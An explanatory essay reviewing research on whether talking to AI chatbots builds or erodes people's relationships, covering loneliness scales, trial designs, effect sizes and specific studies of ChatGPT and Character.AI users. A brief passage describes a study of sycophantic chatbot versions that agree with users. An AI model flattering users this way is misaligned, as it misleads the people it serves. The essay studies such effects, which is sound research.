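# Does talking to AI build or erode people's ability to relate to each other? The studies and what they measure

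## What is being measured, and how a study can measure it

Relational capacities are the skills, habits and expectations that people bring to forming and keeping relationships with each other. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether talking to AI chatbots builds or erodes these capacities. Some of the research is about companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, which act as a friend or partner. The rest is about general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for many kinds of tasks and which some people also confide in.

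In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Such conversations are still a small part of what assistants do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. If assistants change how people relate to each other, much of the change may therefore come from practical uses, such as asking a chatbot a question instead of a colleague because the chatbot answers faster.

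Published findings on all this conflict, partly because researchers have measured different things under similar names.

### Four outcomes

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection. Social contact is how many people someone interacts with and for how long. Satisfaction with relationships is how the person judges the contact they have. Social skill is how they behave with other people, such as whether they listen, ask questions, disagree without being hurtful, and notice when the other person wants to leave.

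An invented case shows why these need separate measurements. Marta moves to a new city for a job. For the first month she calls her sister most evenings and has supper with a colleague twice a week, but she feels left out because everyone else seems to have friends already. Then she starts talking to a companion chatbot after work. Two months later, she no longer finds the evenings hard, but she calls her sister only about once a month and has supper with the colleague about as often.

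Marta is less lonely, but she also has less contact with people. A researcher would judge her better off by measuring only her loneliness and worse off by measuring only her hours with others, and both measurements would be accurate. Which matters more depends partly on what happens next, because the discomfort she felt in the first month might have pushed her to join a group and meet people, and that discomfort has now eased.

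We can't infer the other two outcomes from either number. She might enjoy the monthly supper more because she relies on it less, or she might find her colleague slow and distracted compared with the chatbot. She might handle a difficult conversation better because she rehearsed it with the chatbot, or worse because she is out of practice. To find out, someone would have to ask her about the suppers and watch her at one.

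### The instruments and what they miss

Researchers mostly measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire often used in a short form with eight statements. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)* gives "I feel left out" as an example. Respondents mark how often each statement applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (always), so totals run from 8 to 32. Some researchers report the average answer instead. None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", which, according to *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees*, serves to reduce bias in the answers.

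One item on the short form, "I am an outgoing person", describes a temperament and is unlikely to change in a month. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, gave the scale to 3,480 pupils and found that this item and the other positively worded one, "I can find companionship when I want it", fitted poorly with the remaining six. They suspected that norms of modesty or careless reading contributed, so the problem may be smaller elsewhere. The companionship item is also a problem for research on chatbots because it does not specify human company, so Marta could truthfully answer "always" and mean the chatbot.

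The usual measure of social contact is the Lubben Social Network Scale. Its short form has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. In the version that *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* sets out, one question asks how many friends the respondent is in touch with at least monthly. The other two ask how many they could call on for help and how many they could talk to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), so the total ranges from 0 to 30. A total below 12 counts as a sign of social isolation because, as *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains, it means the respondent has, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of contact or support.

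The Lubben scale counts people without recording hours, and it sets the threshold for contact at once a month. Marta still hears from her sister and sees her colleague monthly, so she could answer all six questions exactly as she did before she began using the chatbot, even though she has lost most of her time with other people. The scale suits its original purpose of finding isolated people, but in a study lasting a few weeks, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the amount of contact stayed the same.

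Kirk and colleagues administered both scales, then combined most of the answers into a single "social health" score because the answers tended to correlate across participants. This is a defensible way to reduce noise, but when loneliness falls and contact also shrinks, the two changes partly cancel in the combined score.

A daily diary can record social contact that the Lubben questions miss. Every evening, or at prompts during the day, participants report how many people they interacted with and for how long. Zhao and colleagues sent eleven such surveys during their experiment. A typical question would be "How many people did you spend time with today?" Answers are given as a number of people, or as minutes or hours for questions about duration. Because participants report on the same day, they have less to remember. But a chat with a cashier can count as much as an hour with a sister,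 and filling in a form about their social life every night may prompt people to improve it.

Satisfaction has no comparably standard instrument. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their satisfaction with their social interactions on a 7-point scale. Such a rating depends on both how the interactions went and what the person expected of them. If a month of talking to a patient chatbot raises someone's expectations, their rating of a colleague can fall even though the colleague behaves as before.

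Social skill is the hardest of the four to measure, because people are poor judges of their own. The better method is to record them talking, for instance for ten minutes with a stranger or with an actor who plays an angry friend, and have raters score the recording without knowing which group the speaker belonged to. The raters score particular behaviours, such as "acknowledges the other person's point of view", perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers check that independent raters agree. This method is expensive, and it measures what people can do while someone is watching, which may differ from what they bother to do at home. Most long studies of chatbot use have not used it. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, leave the effect on perspective-taking and other social skills for later work.

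### Displacement and stimulation

The two main hypotheses are older than chatbots. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) tested both on teenagers who talked to people online. The displacement hypothesis is that online communication takes time away from existing friends, so the friendships get worse and well-being falls. The stimulation hypothesis is that it leads to more time with existing friends, so the friendships get better and well-being rises.

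The stimulation hypothesis is harder to apply to chatbots because messaging a chatbot, unlike messaging a friend, is not contact with another person. Any gain has to come indirectly, through practice, encouragement or spare time. In *Loneliness and Social Internet Use*, Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo describe the internet as useful against loneliness when it serves as a "way station" on the route to other people. A chatbot that helps someone draft an apology to a brother would fit that description. Zhao and colleagues add the possibility that an assistant finishes the work sooner and leaves the evening free. They also distinguish two ways in which practical use can displace people. The assistant may replace someone the user would have asked for help, or it may take over a task that used to bring the user into contact with others.

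| Outcome | Under displacement | Under stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Rises as friendships thin out, though the chatbot's company may lower it for a while | Falls, because the person sees more of others |
| Social contact | Fewer people, less time | More people, more time |
| Satisfaction with relationships | Falls as friendships suffer neglect | Rises as friendships get more attention |
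| Social skill | Weakens for want of practice | Improves, if practice with the chatbot carries over |

A short-term fall in loneliness fits both columns, so it does little to decide between the hypotheses. Contact with other people separates them best. Social skill should separate them too, but it probably changes too slowly to register in a study of two to four weeks. Neither hypothesis covers a shift in expectations, which could lower satisfaction even if people spend just as many hours with friends. Both hypotheses could also be true, for different users. If a chatbot leads some users to socialize more and others less, the average effect may be near zero even if nearly everyone is affected.

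### Four kinds of study

Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or to join a control group for comparison, whether or not they would have chosen to use one. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike at the start in temperament, loneliness and everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the chatbot. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether people changed because of the chatbot or because of something else, such as Christmas. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own trial, which gave all participants some version of ChatGPT.

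The question a trial answers depends on what its control group does. In the trial behind UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students either chatted with a supportive AI, texted a fellow student they did not know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. This design tests whether the chatbot eases loneliness more than a small daily ritual does, and whether it does so as much as a person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games on a comparable platform, which keeps screen time and routine roughly equal and leaves companionship as the main difference. The weakness of all such trials is that they study new users on a set schedule, and someone who talks to Replika because a researcher requires it may not respond like someone who sought it out.

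Another approach is to give everyone a chatbot and vary its behaviour. Kirk and colleagues adjusted one model in steps from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Ibrahim and colleagues had one version agree with users, another stay neutral and a third challenge them, and they added a fourth group without any AI. This design shows how a model's traits affect the people who talk to it, which is the most useful thing for a developer to know. Comparing versions alone cannot show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because two versions with the same results could be equally good or equally bad for their users.

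In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, without intervening. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. No trial has run that long, and panel studies capture people's ordinary use. But people choose whether and how much to use a chatbot, and because of this self-selection, heavy users may have differed from light users before they started. Repeated surveys help establish which change came first, and cross-lagged models use this information, but only for things the researchers measured every time. The study recorded in-person time with other people only at the follow-up, so its data cannot show whether heavier chatbot use came before or after a drop in that time.

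Finally, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, which takes AI away from people who already use it. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 regular users of ChatGPT and blocked their access to AI assistants for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group. The design shows how an established habit affects the people who have it, and as non-users become scarce, it may be the main way left to run a randomized trial. But only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excludes those who need it most. Removing AI also doesn't simply reverse the effects of adopting it. Without her chatbot, Marta might ring her sister the same night, or she might have lost the habit of ringing her and sit there bored.

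### Reading the numbers

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert differences into standard deviations (SD), where one SD is roughly the typical distance between a participant's score and the average. Cohen's *d* is a common effect size of this kind, and a value of 0.1 is small. In Fang and colleagues' study, the SD of loneliness at the start was 0.77 on the 1-to-4 version of the UCLA scale. A fall of 0.1 SD there is about 0.6 points on the 8-to-32 version, equivalent to six in ten people changing one of their eight answers by one step, from "sometimes" to "rarely". With an effect of this size, a random member of the treated group would be less lonely than a random member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. This is a negligible difference for one person, but it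 might still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. An estimate of 0.10 SD with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19 suggests a real but possibly trivial effect. With an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, "no significant effect" would mean that the result was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a respectable benefit. When no effect exists, about one comparison in twenty will still be significant by chance, so careful researchers publish their list of main outcomes before they see the data (preregistration) and apply a stricter test when the list is long.

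A study needs large groups to detect small effects. With 300 people in each of two groups and one questionnaire at the end, the interval extends about 0.16 SD either side of the estimate, too wide to pick out an effect of 0.1. Adding a questionnaire at the start helps because researchers can then adjust for differences that people already had. This multiplies the interval's width by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after, so it helps more when scores are stable. Xu and colleagues retested 352 pupils within four weeks and found a correlation of 0.67, which would reduce the 0.16 to about 0.12. Halving the interval by recruitment alone would take four times as many people.

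Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. If the chatbot bores or upsets some people and they leave, those who remain will make it look better than it was. Attrition does the most damage when it differs between groups, because it undoes the balance created by random assignment. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the treatment group but only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, so the researchers had to correct for the gap statistically. Such corrections rest on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check.

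Participants also don't always follow instructions. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. Someone in the no-AI group who secretly uses ChatGPT still counts as a member of that group. This preserves the balance between the groups but makes the effect look smaller than it would if everyone complied. Fang and colleagues instead excluded participants who skipped too many daily tasks, wrote too little or used the wrong mode of the chatbot. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained. Their results describe people who will talk to a chatbot on request every day for four weeks, who may be unusual.

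Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researchers expect and, knowingly or not, respond accordingly. The risk is considerable here because almost every outcome is self-reported. It is lower when people do not know which version of a chatbot they have, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. It is higher in a deactivation experiment, because participants know they are going two weeks without AI, and many will have read that screens make people lonely. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for a day partly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. That narrows the difference in what the groups expect, but someone on day twelve of a ban still has more reason to look for an improvement and report it than someone whose ban ended after one day.

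## The four-week ChatGPT trial and its heavy users

People who warn that heavy ChatGPT use makes users lonelier often cite a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fang and colleagues published in March 2025. A later revision dropped several of the original findings from the abstract. It keeps the finding about heavy users, but that finding depends on how much participants used ChatGPT, which the researchers let them choose.

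### What the participants did

The researchers asked participants to talk to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 adults completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (how they talked to the model) and a conversation type (what they talked about).

Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice that the researchers had instructed to be formal and even, or spoke to an engaging voice instructed to be lively and emotionally expressive. Their conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal. In the open-ended type, people talked about whatever they liked. In the other two, they received a prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for (personal) or how historical events shaped modern technology (non-personal). Combining the three modes with the three conversation types gives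 nine groups of about 109 people each.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. The eight-statement UCLA scale measured loneliness, with answers averaged to give a score from 1 to 4. The short Lubben scale measured social contact, averaged to give a score from 0 to 5. The other two questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5, were about the chatbot. One measured emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. The other measured problematic use, which means use that a person struggles to control or that interferes with the rest of their life.

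Of the trial's outcomes, only loneliness and social contact directly concern how people relate to each other. Someone can grow attached to a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before. The Lubben scale, which measures social contact using a monthly threshold, could easily miss a change over four weeks.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, which was barely more than the minimum and added up to about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Someone who confides in a chatbot for an hour every evening reaches that total by the third day. Participants and the model exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly eleven per person per day. The trial can therefore mainly show the effect of a short daily chat.

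### Two versions of the results

The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the same 981 people and the same four outcomes, but its conclusions about the assigned modes and conversation types are different.

| Comparison | March 2025 version | Revised abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Less loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrinks at high use, especially with the neutral voice | No significant effect |
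| Personal instead of open-ended conversation | Slightly more loneliness, somewhat less dependence | No significant effect |
| Non-personal instead of open-ended conversation | More dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| More daily use | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less social contact | Consistently worse outcomes |
| Differences between users | Stronger attachment tendencies go with loneliness, trust in the chatbot with dependence | Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it go with dependence and problematic use |

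The revised title also drops the word "randomized", although the abstract still describes a randomized experiment and the researchers did randomly assign participants to modes and conversation types.

The revised abstract gives no reason for the change, but the March version contains a likely one. That version uses two kinds of statistical model. The first, a mixed-effects model, accounts for several answers coming from the same person, and it already showed no significant effects of mode or conversation type. The second, an ordinary regression, treats every row of data as a separate person. Its table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Residual degrees of freedom are the number of rows minus the number of estimated coefficients, so they can't exceed the number of rows.

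Five weekly rows for each of 981 people make 4,905 rows, and a regression with nine coefficients would leave exactly 4,896 degrees of freedom. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Fang and colleagues don't describe the regression this way. If it is right, the software treated the data as if it came from almost five thousand people.

This matters because a person's answers in week three mostly repeat their answers from week two. If the five rows were exact copies, the software would understate the standard error (how far an estimate typically varies from sample to sample) by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An estimate that seemed to be three standard errors from zero (*p* = 0.003) would really be 1.3 from zero (*p* = 0.18). If the rows correlated at 0.7, the factor would still be √(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.9. The error doesn't change the size of an estimate, but it makes the estimate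 look more certain than it is, so small chance differences between groups can look like real findings.

The voice result had another weakness that correct standard errors would not have fixed. The claim was that the advantage of voice disappeared at high use. The trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, but they chose how long to use it, so comparing heavy voice users with heavy text users is no longer a randomized comparison. Speaking to a chatbot on a bus or in an open-plan office is more awkward than typing, so people who spoke to one for twenty minutes a day may have spent more time alone at home than people who typed for as long. The heavy voice users would then be lonelier even if voice and text had identical effects.

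The same problem arises whenever researchers adjust for minutes of use to compare modes "at equal use". If a lively voice keeps some people talking longer, the extra minutes are part of the voice's effect, and the adjustment removes them. Researchers can avoid this by comparing everyone assigned to one mode with everyone assigned to another, however much they used it.

The revised result for that comparison is a fairly informative null. Each mode had about 327 people, so without adjustment, a 95% interval for the difference between two modes would extend about 0.15 SD either side of the estimate. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would narrow that to about 0.11 SD if the scores are as stable as they were among the Chinese pupils whom Xu and colleagues retested. The trial could therefore have detected a moderate effect of voice on loneliness, but it had little chance of detecting one of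 0.05 SD. It is much less informative about combinations such as an engaging voice with personal topics. Two of the nine groups together contain only about 218 people, so the unadjusted interval for the difference between them extends 0.27 SD each way.

Fang and colleagues found that both the participants and the model behaved differently across the conditions, so the null result doesn't simply mean that participants ignored their instructions. It suggests that a few minutes a day of livelier or more personal conversation doesn't change loneliness much within a month.

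Excluding people who used the wrong mode adds some doubt, because it may have affected the groups unequally. For example, a participant assigned to voice who kept typing because a flatmate was asleep would be excluded, whereas someone assigned to text had less reason to switch. The remaining voice users would then be people with more privacy.

### What a coefficient means in this trial

Most of the findings about heavy use are regression coefficients. Fang and colleagues standardized daily use, so one unit is one standard deviation of minutes per day, but they left the outcomes in each questionnaire's original points. A coefficient for use therefore gives the difference in questionnaire points between two people whose daily use is one standard deviation apart, if the model's other variables are equal.

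A hypothetical loneliness coefficient of 0.05 would mean 0.05 points on the 1-to-4 scale, or 0.4 points on the 8-to-32 total. Dividing 0.05 by the starting SD of 0.77 gives about 0.06 SD.

Converting the coefficient of 0.05 to an effect per minute requires dividing it by the SD of daily use. If the SD were three minutes, each extra minute would correspond to less than 0.02 points. Misreading 0.05 as the effect of each extra minute would imply that ten more minutes a day adds half a point on a scale that spans only three points, which would be alarming. Even with the correct conversion, extrapolating to an hour a day would go far beyond nearly all participants' use, and the data don't show that the relationship stays linear that far out.

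Coefficients for different outcomes aren't directly comparable either. The dependence and problematic use scales span four points, the loneliness scale spans three, and the spread of answers differs. If most people answer "never" to nearly every question about needing a chatbot, a difference of 0.05 points can be large relative to the spread. A coefficient for an assigned mode is a difference between two whole groups, so it isn't directly comparable to a coefficient for one standard deviation of use.

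### Why the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT changes loneliness

Every participant had a chatbot, so it is unclear what caused any change in average loneliness over the four weeks. If all nine groups had become less lonely by the same amount, ChatGPT might have helped them all equally or had no effect. Other researchers have since run trials that include groups without a chatbot, such as the journaling group in the UBC trial.

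Although light users come close to being a group without a chatbot, comparing them with heavy users does not fill the gap, because participants chose how much to talk. The researchers assigned everyone a minimum of five minutes, but participants decided whether to do more or less. Those who wanted to talk for twenty minutes probably differed from those who stopped as soon as they could. In a drug trial where a coin toss decides between 10 and 50 milligrams, the people on the high dose are otherwise similar to those on the low dose.

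Events during the trial can also increase both use and loneliness. Suppose Marta, from the earlier example, takes part, and in the second week her colleague goes on leave and their suppers stop. She gets lonelier and, with her evenings empty, talks to ChatGPT for longer. By the final survey she counts as a heavy user whose loneliness has increased. Researchers could not tell from her results whether the chatbot had made those weeks better or worse. A questionnaire from before the trial could not have captured her colleague's leave, which had not yet begun.

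Researchers usually deal with self-selection by adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study. They reason that if heavy and light users began with the same score, a later difference must come from how much they used the chatbot. The adjustment helps, but it can't fully solve the problem because no questionnaire measures loneliness without error.

### How an effect of zero becomes 0.125

An invented population illustrates the problem with exact numbers. Each person has a true level of loneliness, *T*, that never changes, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. *T* has a variance of 1 across the population.

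The researchers never observe *T*. They observe a baseline survey, *B*, and a final survey, *F*, and each is *T* plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The noise might come from a bad night's sleep or a misread question, and it is unrelated to everything else. Use of the chatbot, *U*, has a variance of 1. Lonelier people use it more, so the covariance of *U* and *T* is 0.5. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Since both variances are 1 here, it equals the correlation.)

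The researchers regress final loneliness (*F*) on baseline loneliness (*B*) and use (*U*) to find out whether heavier users end up lonelier than their baseline scores would predict. The coefficient for *U* can be worked out in four steps, which rely on the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. By this theorem, the coefficient equals the slope of *F* on the part of *U* that cannot be predicted from *B*.

1. **Variances and covariances.** The variance of *B* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The two surveys share only *T*, so their covariance is 1. Noise has nothing to do with use, so *U* has a covariance of 0.5 with each survey.
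2. **The unpredicted part of use.** The slope of *U* on *B* is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. The part of use left over is *R* = *U* − 0.4*B*, and its variance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
3. **Its covariance with final loneliness.** This is 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1.
4. **The coefficient.** Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125.

So people whose use is one SD higher score 0.125 points higher at the end than others with the same baseline score, although the chatbot did nothing to them. (The coefficient for the baseline survey is 0.75.)

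This is because two people with the same baseline score may not be equally lonely. One person's score may match their true level, while the other may be lonelier than their score suggests because they answered on a good day. Lonelier people use the chatbot more, so the heavier user is more likely to be the one whose score was too low. In the second survey, that person's score tends to rise towards their true level, so they appear to have become lonelier while using the chatbot even if they haven't.

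If the questionnaire had no measurement error, the variance of *B* would be 1, the slope in the second step would be 0.5, and the covariance in the third would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the false coefficient would disappear. More error makes it larger. The noise in the example implies a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 among the pupils they retested. If noise explained the whole gap between 0.67 and 1, the false coefficient would be about 0.20. Some of the gap surely came from real change in how lonely the pupils felt, so 0.20 is an upper estimate for this population.

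A larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. With 981 people, the false coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.024, which already puts it more than five standard errors from zero.

The regression could also hide a real benefit. If each additional SD of use lowered final loneliness by 0.1 points, the estimate would be 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025, and the chatbot would appear slightly harmful even though it helped. If talkative, sociable people were instead the heavier users, the covariance would be negative, and a chatbot with no effect would appear beneficial.

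A false effect of this size would be a coefficient of roughly 0.09 on the trial's 1-to-4 loneliness scale. The variances in the example are made up, so this is not an estimate of the trial's bias. But it shows that noise in the baseline survey alone can produce associations large enough to matter when the effects being studied are small.

Another explanation for why dependence and problematic use are linked to minutes of use is that people who use something more tend to agree with statements about using it too much. The link that Fang and colleagues found between trust in the chatbot and dependence on it could run either way, since people may come to trust what they already rely on.

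### How to assign the dose

Researchers could settle the matter by randomizing the minutes. They might ask half the participants for five minutes a day and half for thirty, and then compare the two groups as assigned. Many people in the second group would fall short, which matters less than it seems. Suppose the groups averaged 6 and 20 minutes and finished 0.07 points apart on loneliness. Dividing 0.07 by the 14-minute difference gives 0.005 points per minute, an estimate that doesn't depend on who felt like talking longer. It does require that the request itself affects loneliness only through the minutes, so a participant who resents the half-hour, or who skips a phone call to fit it in, raises the question of what exactly the study is measuring. (A skipped phone call would be displacement, so most researchers would want to count it.)

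The assigned modes may not work in the same way, even if people talked longer to one than to another, because a voice could affect loneliness by how it sounds as well as by how long it keeps people talking. Dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in minutes would include any effect of the sound in the estimated effect of the minutes.

Until a study assigns people different amounts of chatbot use, the association with heavy use is better evidence of who is struggling than of why. Developers may still be able to treat long daily use as a warning sign that someone is in difficulty, whatever the cause. But telling those users to cut down assumes that the chatbot is the cause.

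### How concentrated emotional use is

MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing* presents the trial together with a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing on ChatGPT*, by Jason Phang and colleagues (2025). Phang and colleagues discuss the same trial and also examine how people used ChatGPT without an assigned schedule. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. The classifiers used language models to detect, for instance, whether a user was seeking emotional support. The researchers focused especially on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for spoken conversation.

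Most conversations contained no emotional cues, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues that did appear. Even among heavy voice users, only a small group had emotional exchanges in a large part of their conversations, and this group was more likely to agree that ChatGPT was a friend. Both on the platform and in the trial, very high use was associated with signs of dependence.

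Because emotional conversations are concentrated among a few users, a low average can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users with 100 conversations each, 990 users might have one emotional conversation in every 200, or 495 in total, while the other ten have one in every two, or 500 in total. Emotional conversations could then fairly be called rare, at about 1% of the whole, but half of them would belong to ten people for whom they are an ordinary part of the day. A developer worried about dependence therefore needs to know the share of users who have such conversations often, not only the share of conversations that are emotional, and should ideally follow the same users over time. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its safety tests.

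The classifiers detect emotional language, so a request for help with dialogue in a romance novel may trigger one. They also miss practical use that replaces human contact, such as a man asking ChatGPT instead of his neighbour how to fix his bicycle. The surveys reached people who had already settled into their habits, so the friendship finding has the same self-selection problem as the minutes of use in the trial. Lonely people may look for a friend in ChatGPT, or people may become lonely after befriending it.

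The analysis also shows that the trial could reveal little about the people its critics worry about most. A heavy user in the trial might have spent ten or fifteen minutes a day with ChatGPT at a researcher's request, while a heavy user on the platform chose to use voice far more than most people did. If one user in a hundred has a strongly emotional pattern of use, as in the invented example, a sample of 981 would include about ten of them, or roughly one in each of the nine groups. ChatGPT could have done those ten people a great deal of good or harm without noticeably changing the average.

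## Studies of people who chose to use a chatbot

The four-week trial could provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot every night. Researchers can survey these people or read what they write online, and can follow them for a year instead of a month. But because these people chose to use a chatbot, they may already have differed from people who didn't.

### A year of surveys in four countries

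In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults for 12 months to find out which comes first, loneliness or talking to chatbots. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of the study's four surveys, half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

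Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, and how emotionally isolated they had felt during that time. Social purposes included advice on life decisions, regular chats and companionship, so someone who consulted ChatGPT about a job offer counts as a social user, along with someone who has a Replika partner. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use, so the results depend on fewer than 650 users per survey.

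Only 979 people (46%) answered all four surveys, and another 466 answered three. The remaining 704 answered one or two, and the responses of those who answered once can't be used to estimate change.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, four months later. More chatbot use also predicted more isolation four months later. When they repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

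So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the second effect appeared on only one of the two measures. In the abstract of an earlier version, Folk and Dunn called the evidence on both points "consistent". They dropped that word from the published abstract but kept a warning that the analyses were exploratory.

### How a cross-lagged model works

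To ask which of two things comes first, researchers usually fit a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

- isolation in the next survey = *a* × isolation now + *b* × chatbot use now + error
- chatbot use in the next survey = *c* × chatbot use now + *d* × isolation now + error

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how stable each quantity is, and *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged coefficients. If *b* is positive, then among people who are equally isolated now, those who use chatbots more tend to be more isolated four months later. If *d* is positive, then among people who use chatbots equally now, those who are more isolated tend to use them more later.

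Small values of *b* can add up. If *b* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.5, with everything in standard deviations (SD), someone who keeps their use one SD higher than before will be 0.05 SD more isolated after four months than they would have been. Every four months after that, half of the difference carries over and another 0.05 is added, so it reaches 0.075 after eight months and about 0.09 after a year. It levels off at 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.10.

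The equation for isolation is the same kind of regression that produced a false coefficient of 0.125 for a harmless chatbot in the previous section's invented population. That error arose because some people were always lonelier than others and also used the chatbot more. To avoid it, researchers have to separate differences between people from changes within a person.

Suppose Marta talks to a chatbot on 60 evenings in a typical four-month period and rates her isolation at 5 out of 7. Her sister talks to one on 5 evenings and rates her own isolation at 2. Suppose also that for both women, ten extra evenings in one period lower isolation by half a point in the next. The chatbot then helps both women, and following either of them over time would show this. Comparing the sisters would make it look harmful, because the heavier user is three points more isolated. A model that mixes the two comparisons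 could give a positive, negative or zero coefficient.

A random-intercept cross-lagged model separates people's usual levels from passing changes by giving each person their own baseline. It tests whether Marta feels more isolated than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual. Fitting the model takes at least three surveys, because two don't provide enough information to distinguish a usual level from a passing change. Folk and Dunn's conclusion that increased use predicted increased loneliness is a claim about change within a person, so its reliability depends on how well the model separates the two.

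Even a perfect separation removes only what stays constant about a person. Folk and Dunn therefore also asked about moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that none of these events predicted more chatbot use later, although people who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later. These events are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Gradually becoming depressed is a more plausible explanation, since it could increase someone's chatbot use in the spring and their isolation in the summer.

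### What a single question does to the result

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with one question. The answer to a single question depends heavily on the respondent's mood and how they read the wording. Averaging the answers to several questions cancels out some of this noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of eight equally good questions has a reliability of (8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 0.89.

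Noise in the outcome mostly widens the confidence interval, but noise in the earlier score can create a false effect. In the previous section's invented population, using eight such questions instead of one would cut the false coefficient from 0.29 to 0.07. A noisy measure could therefore by itself produce an effect that appears with one question and vanishes with a longer scale, as it did for Folk and Dunn, at least in a model without personal baselines.

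Dunn gives a different explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She argues that social connection is close to a person's settled view of themselves, which a few months of chatbot use is unlikely to reshape. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect would appear there first. This is also plausible. A scale with several questions about isolation over the past four months would help to decide between the explanations, because it would be both reliable and quick to change. If Dunn is right, the effect should still appear on that scale.

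The two results may not conflict. If the estimates were 0.05 for isolation and 0.03 for loss of connection, each with a margin of error of 0.04, only the first would be statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### Character.AI users and their chats

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories for an extra $20, a total of 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

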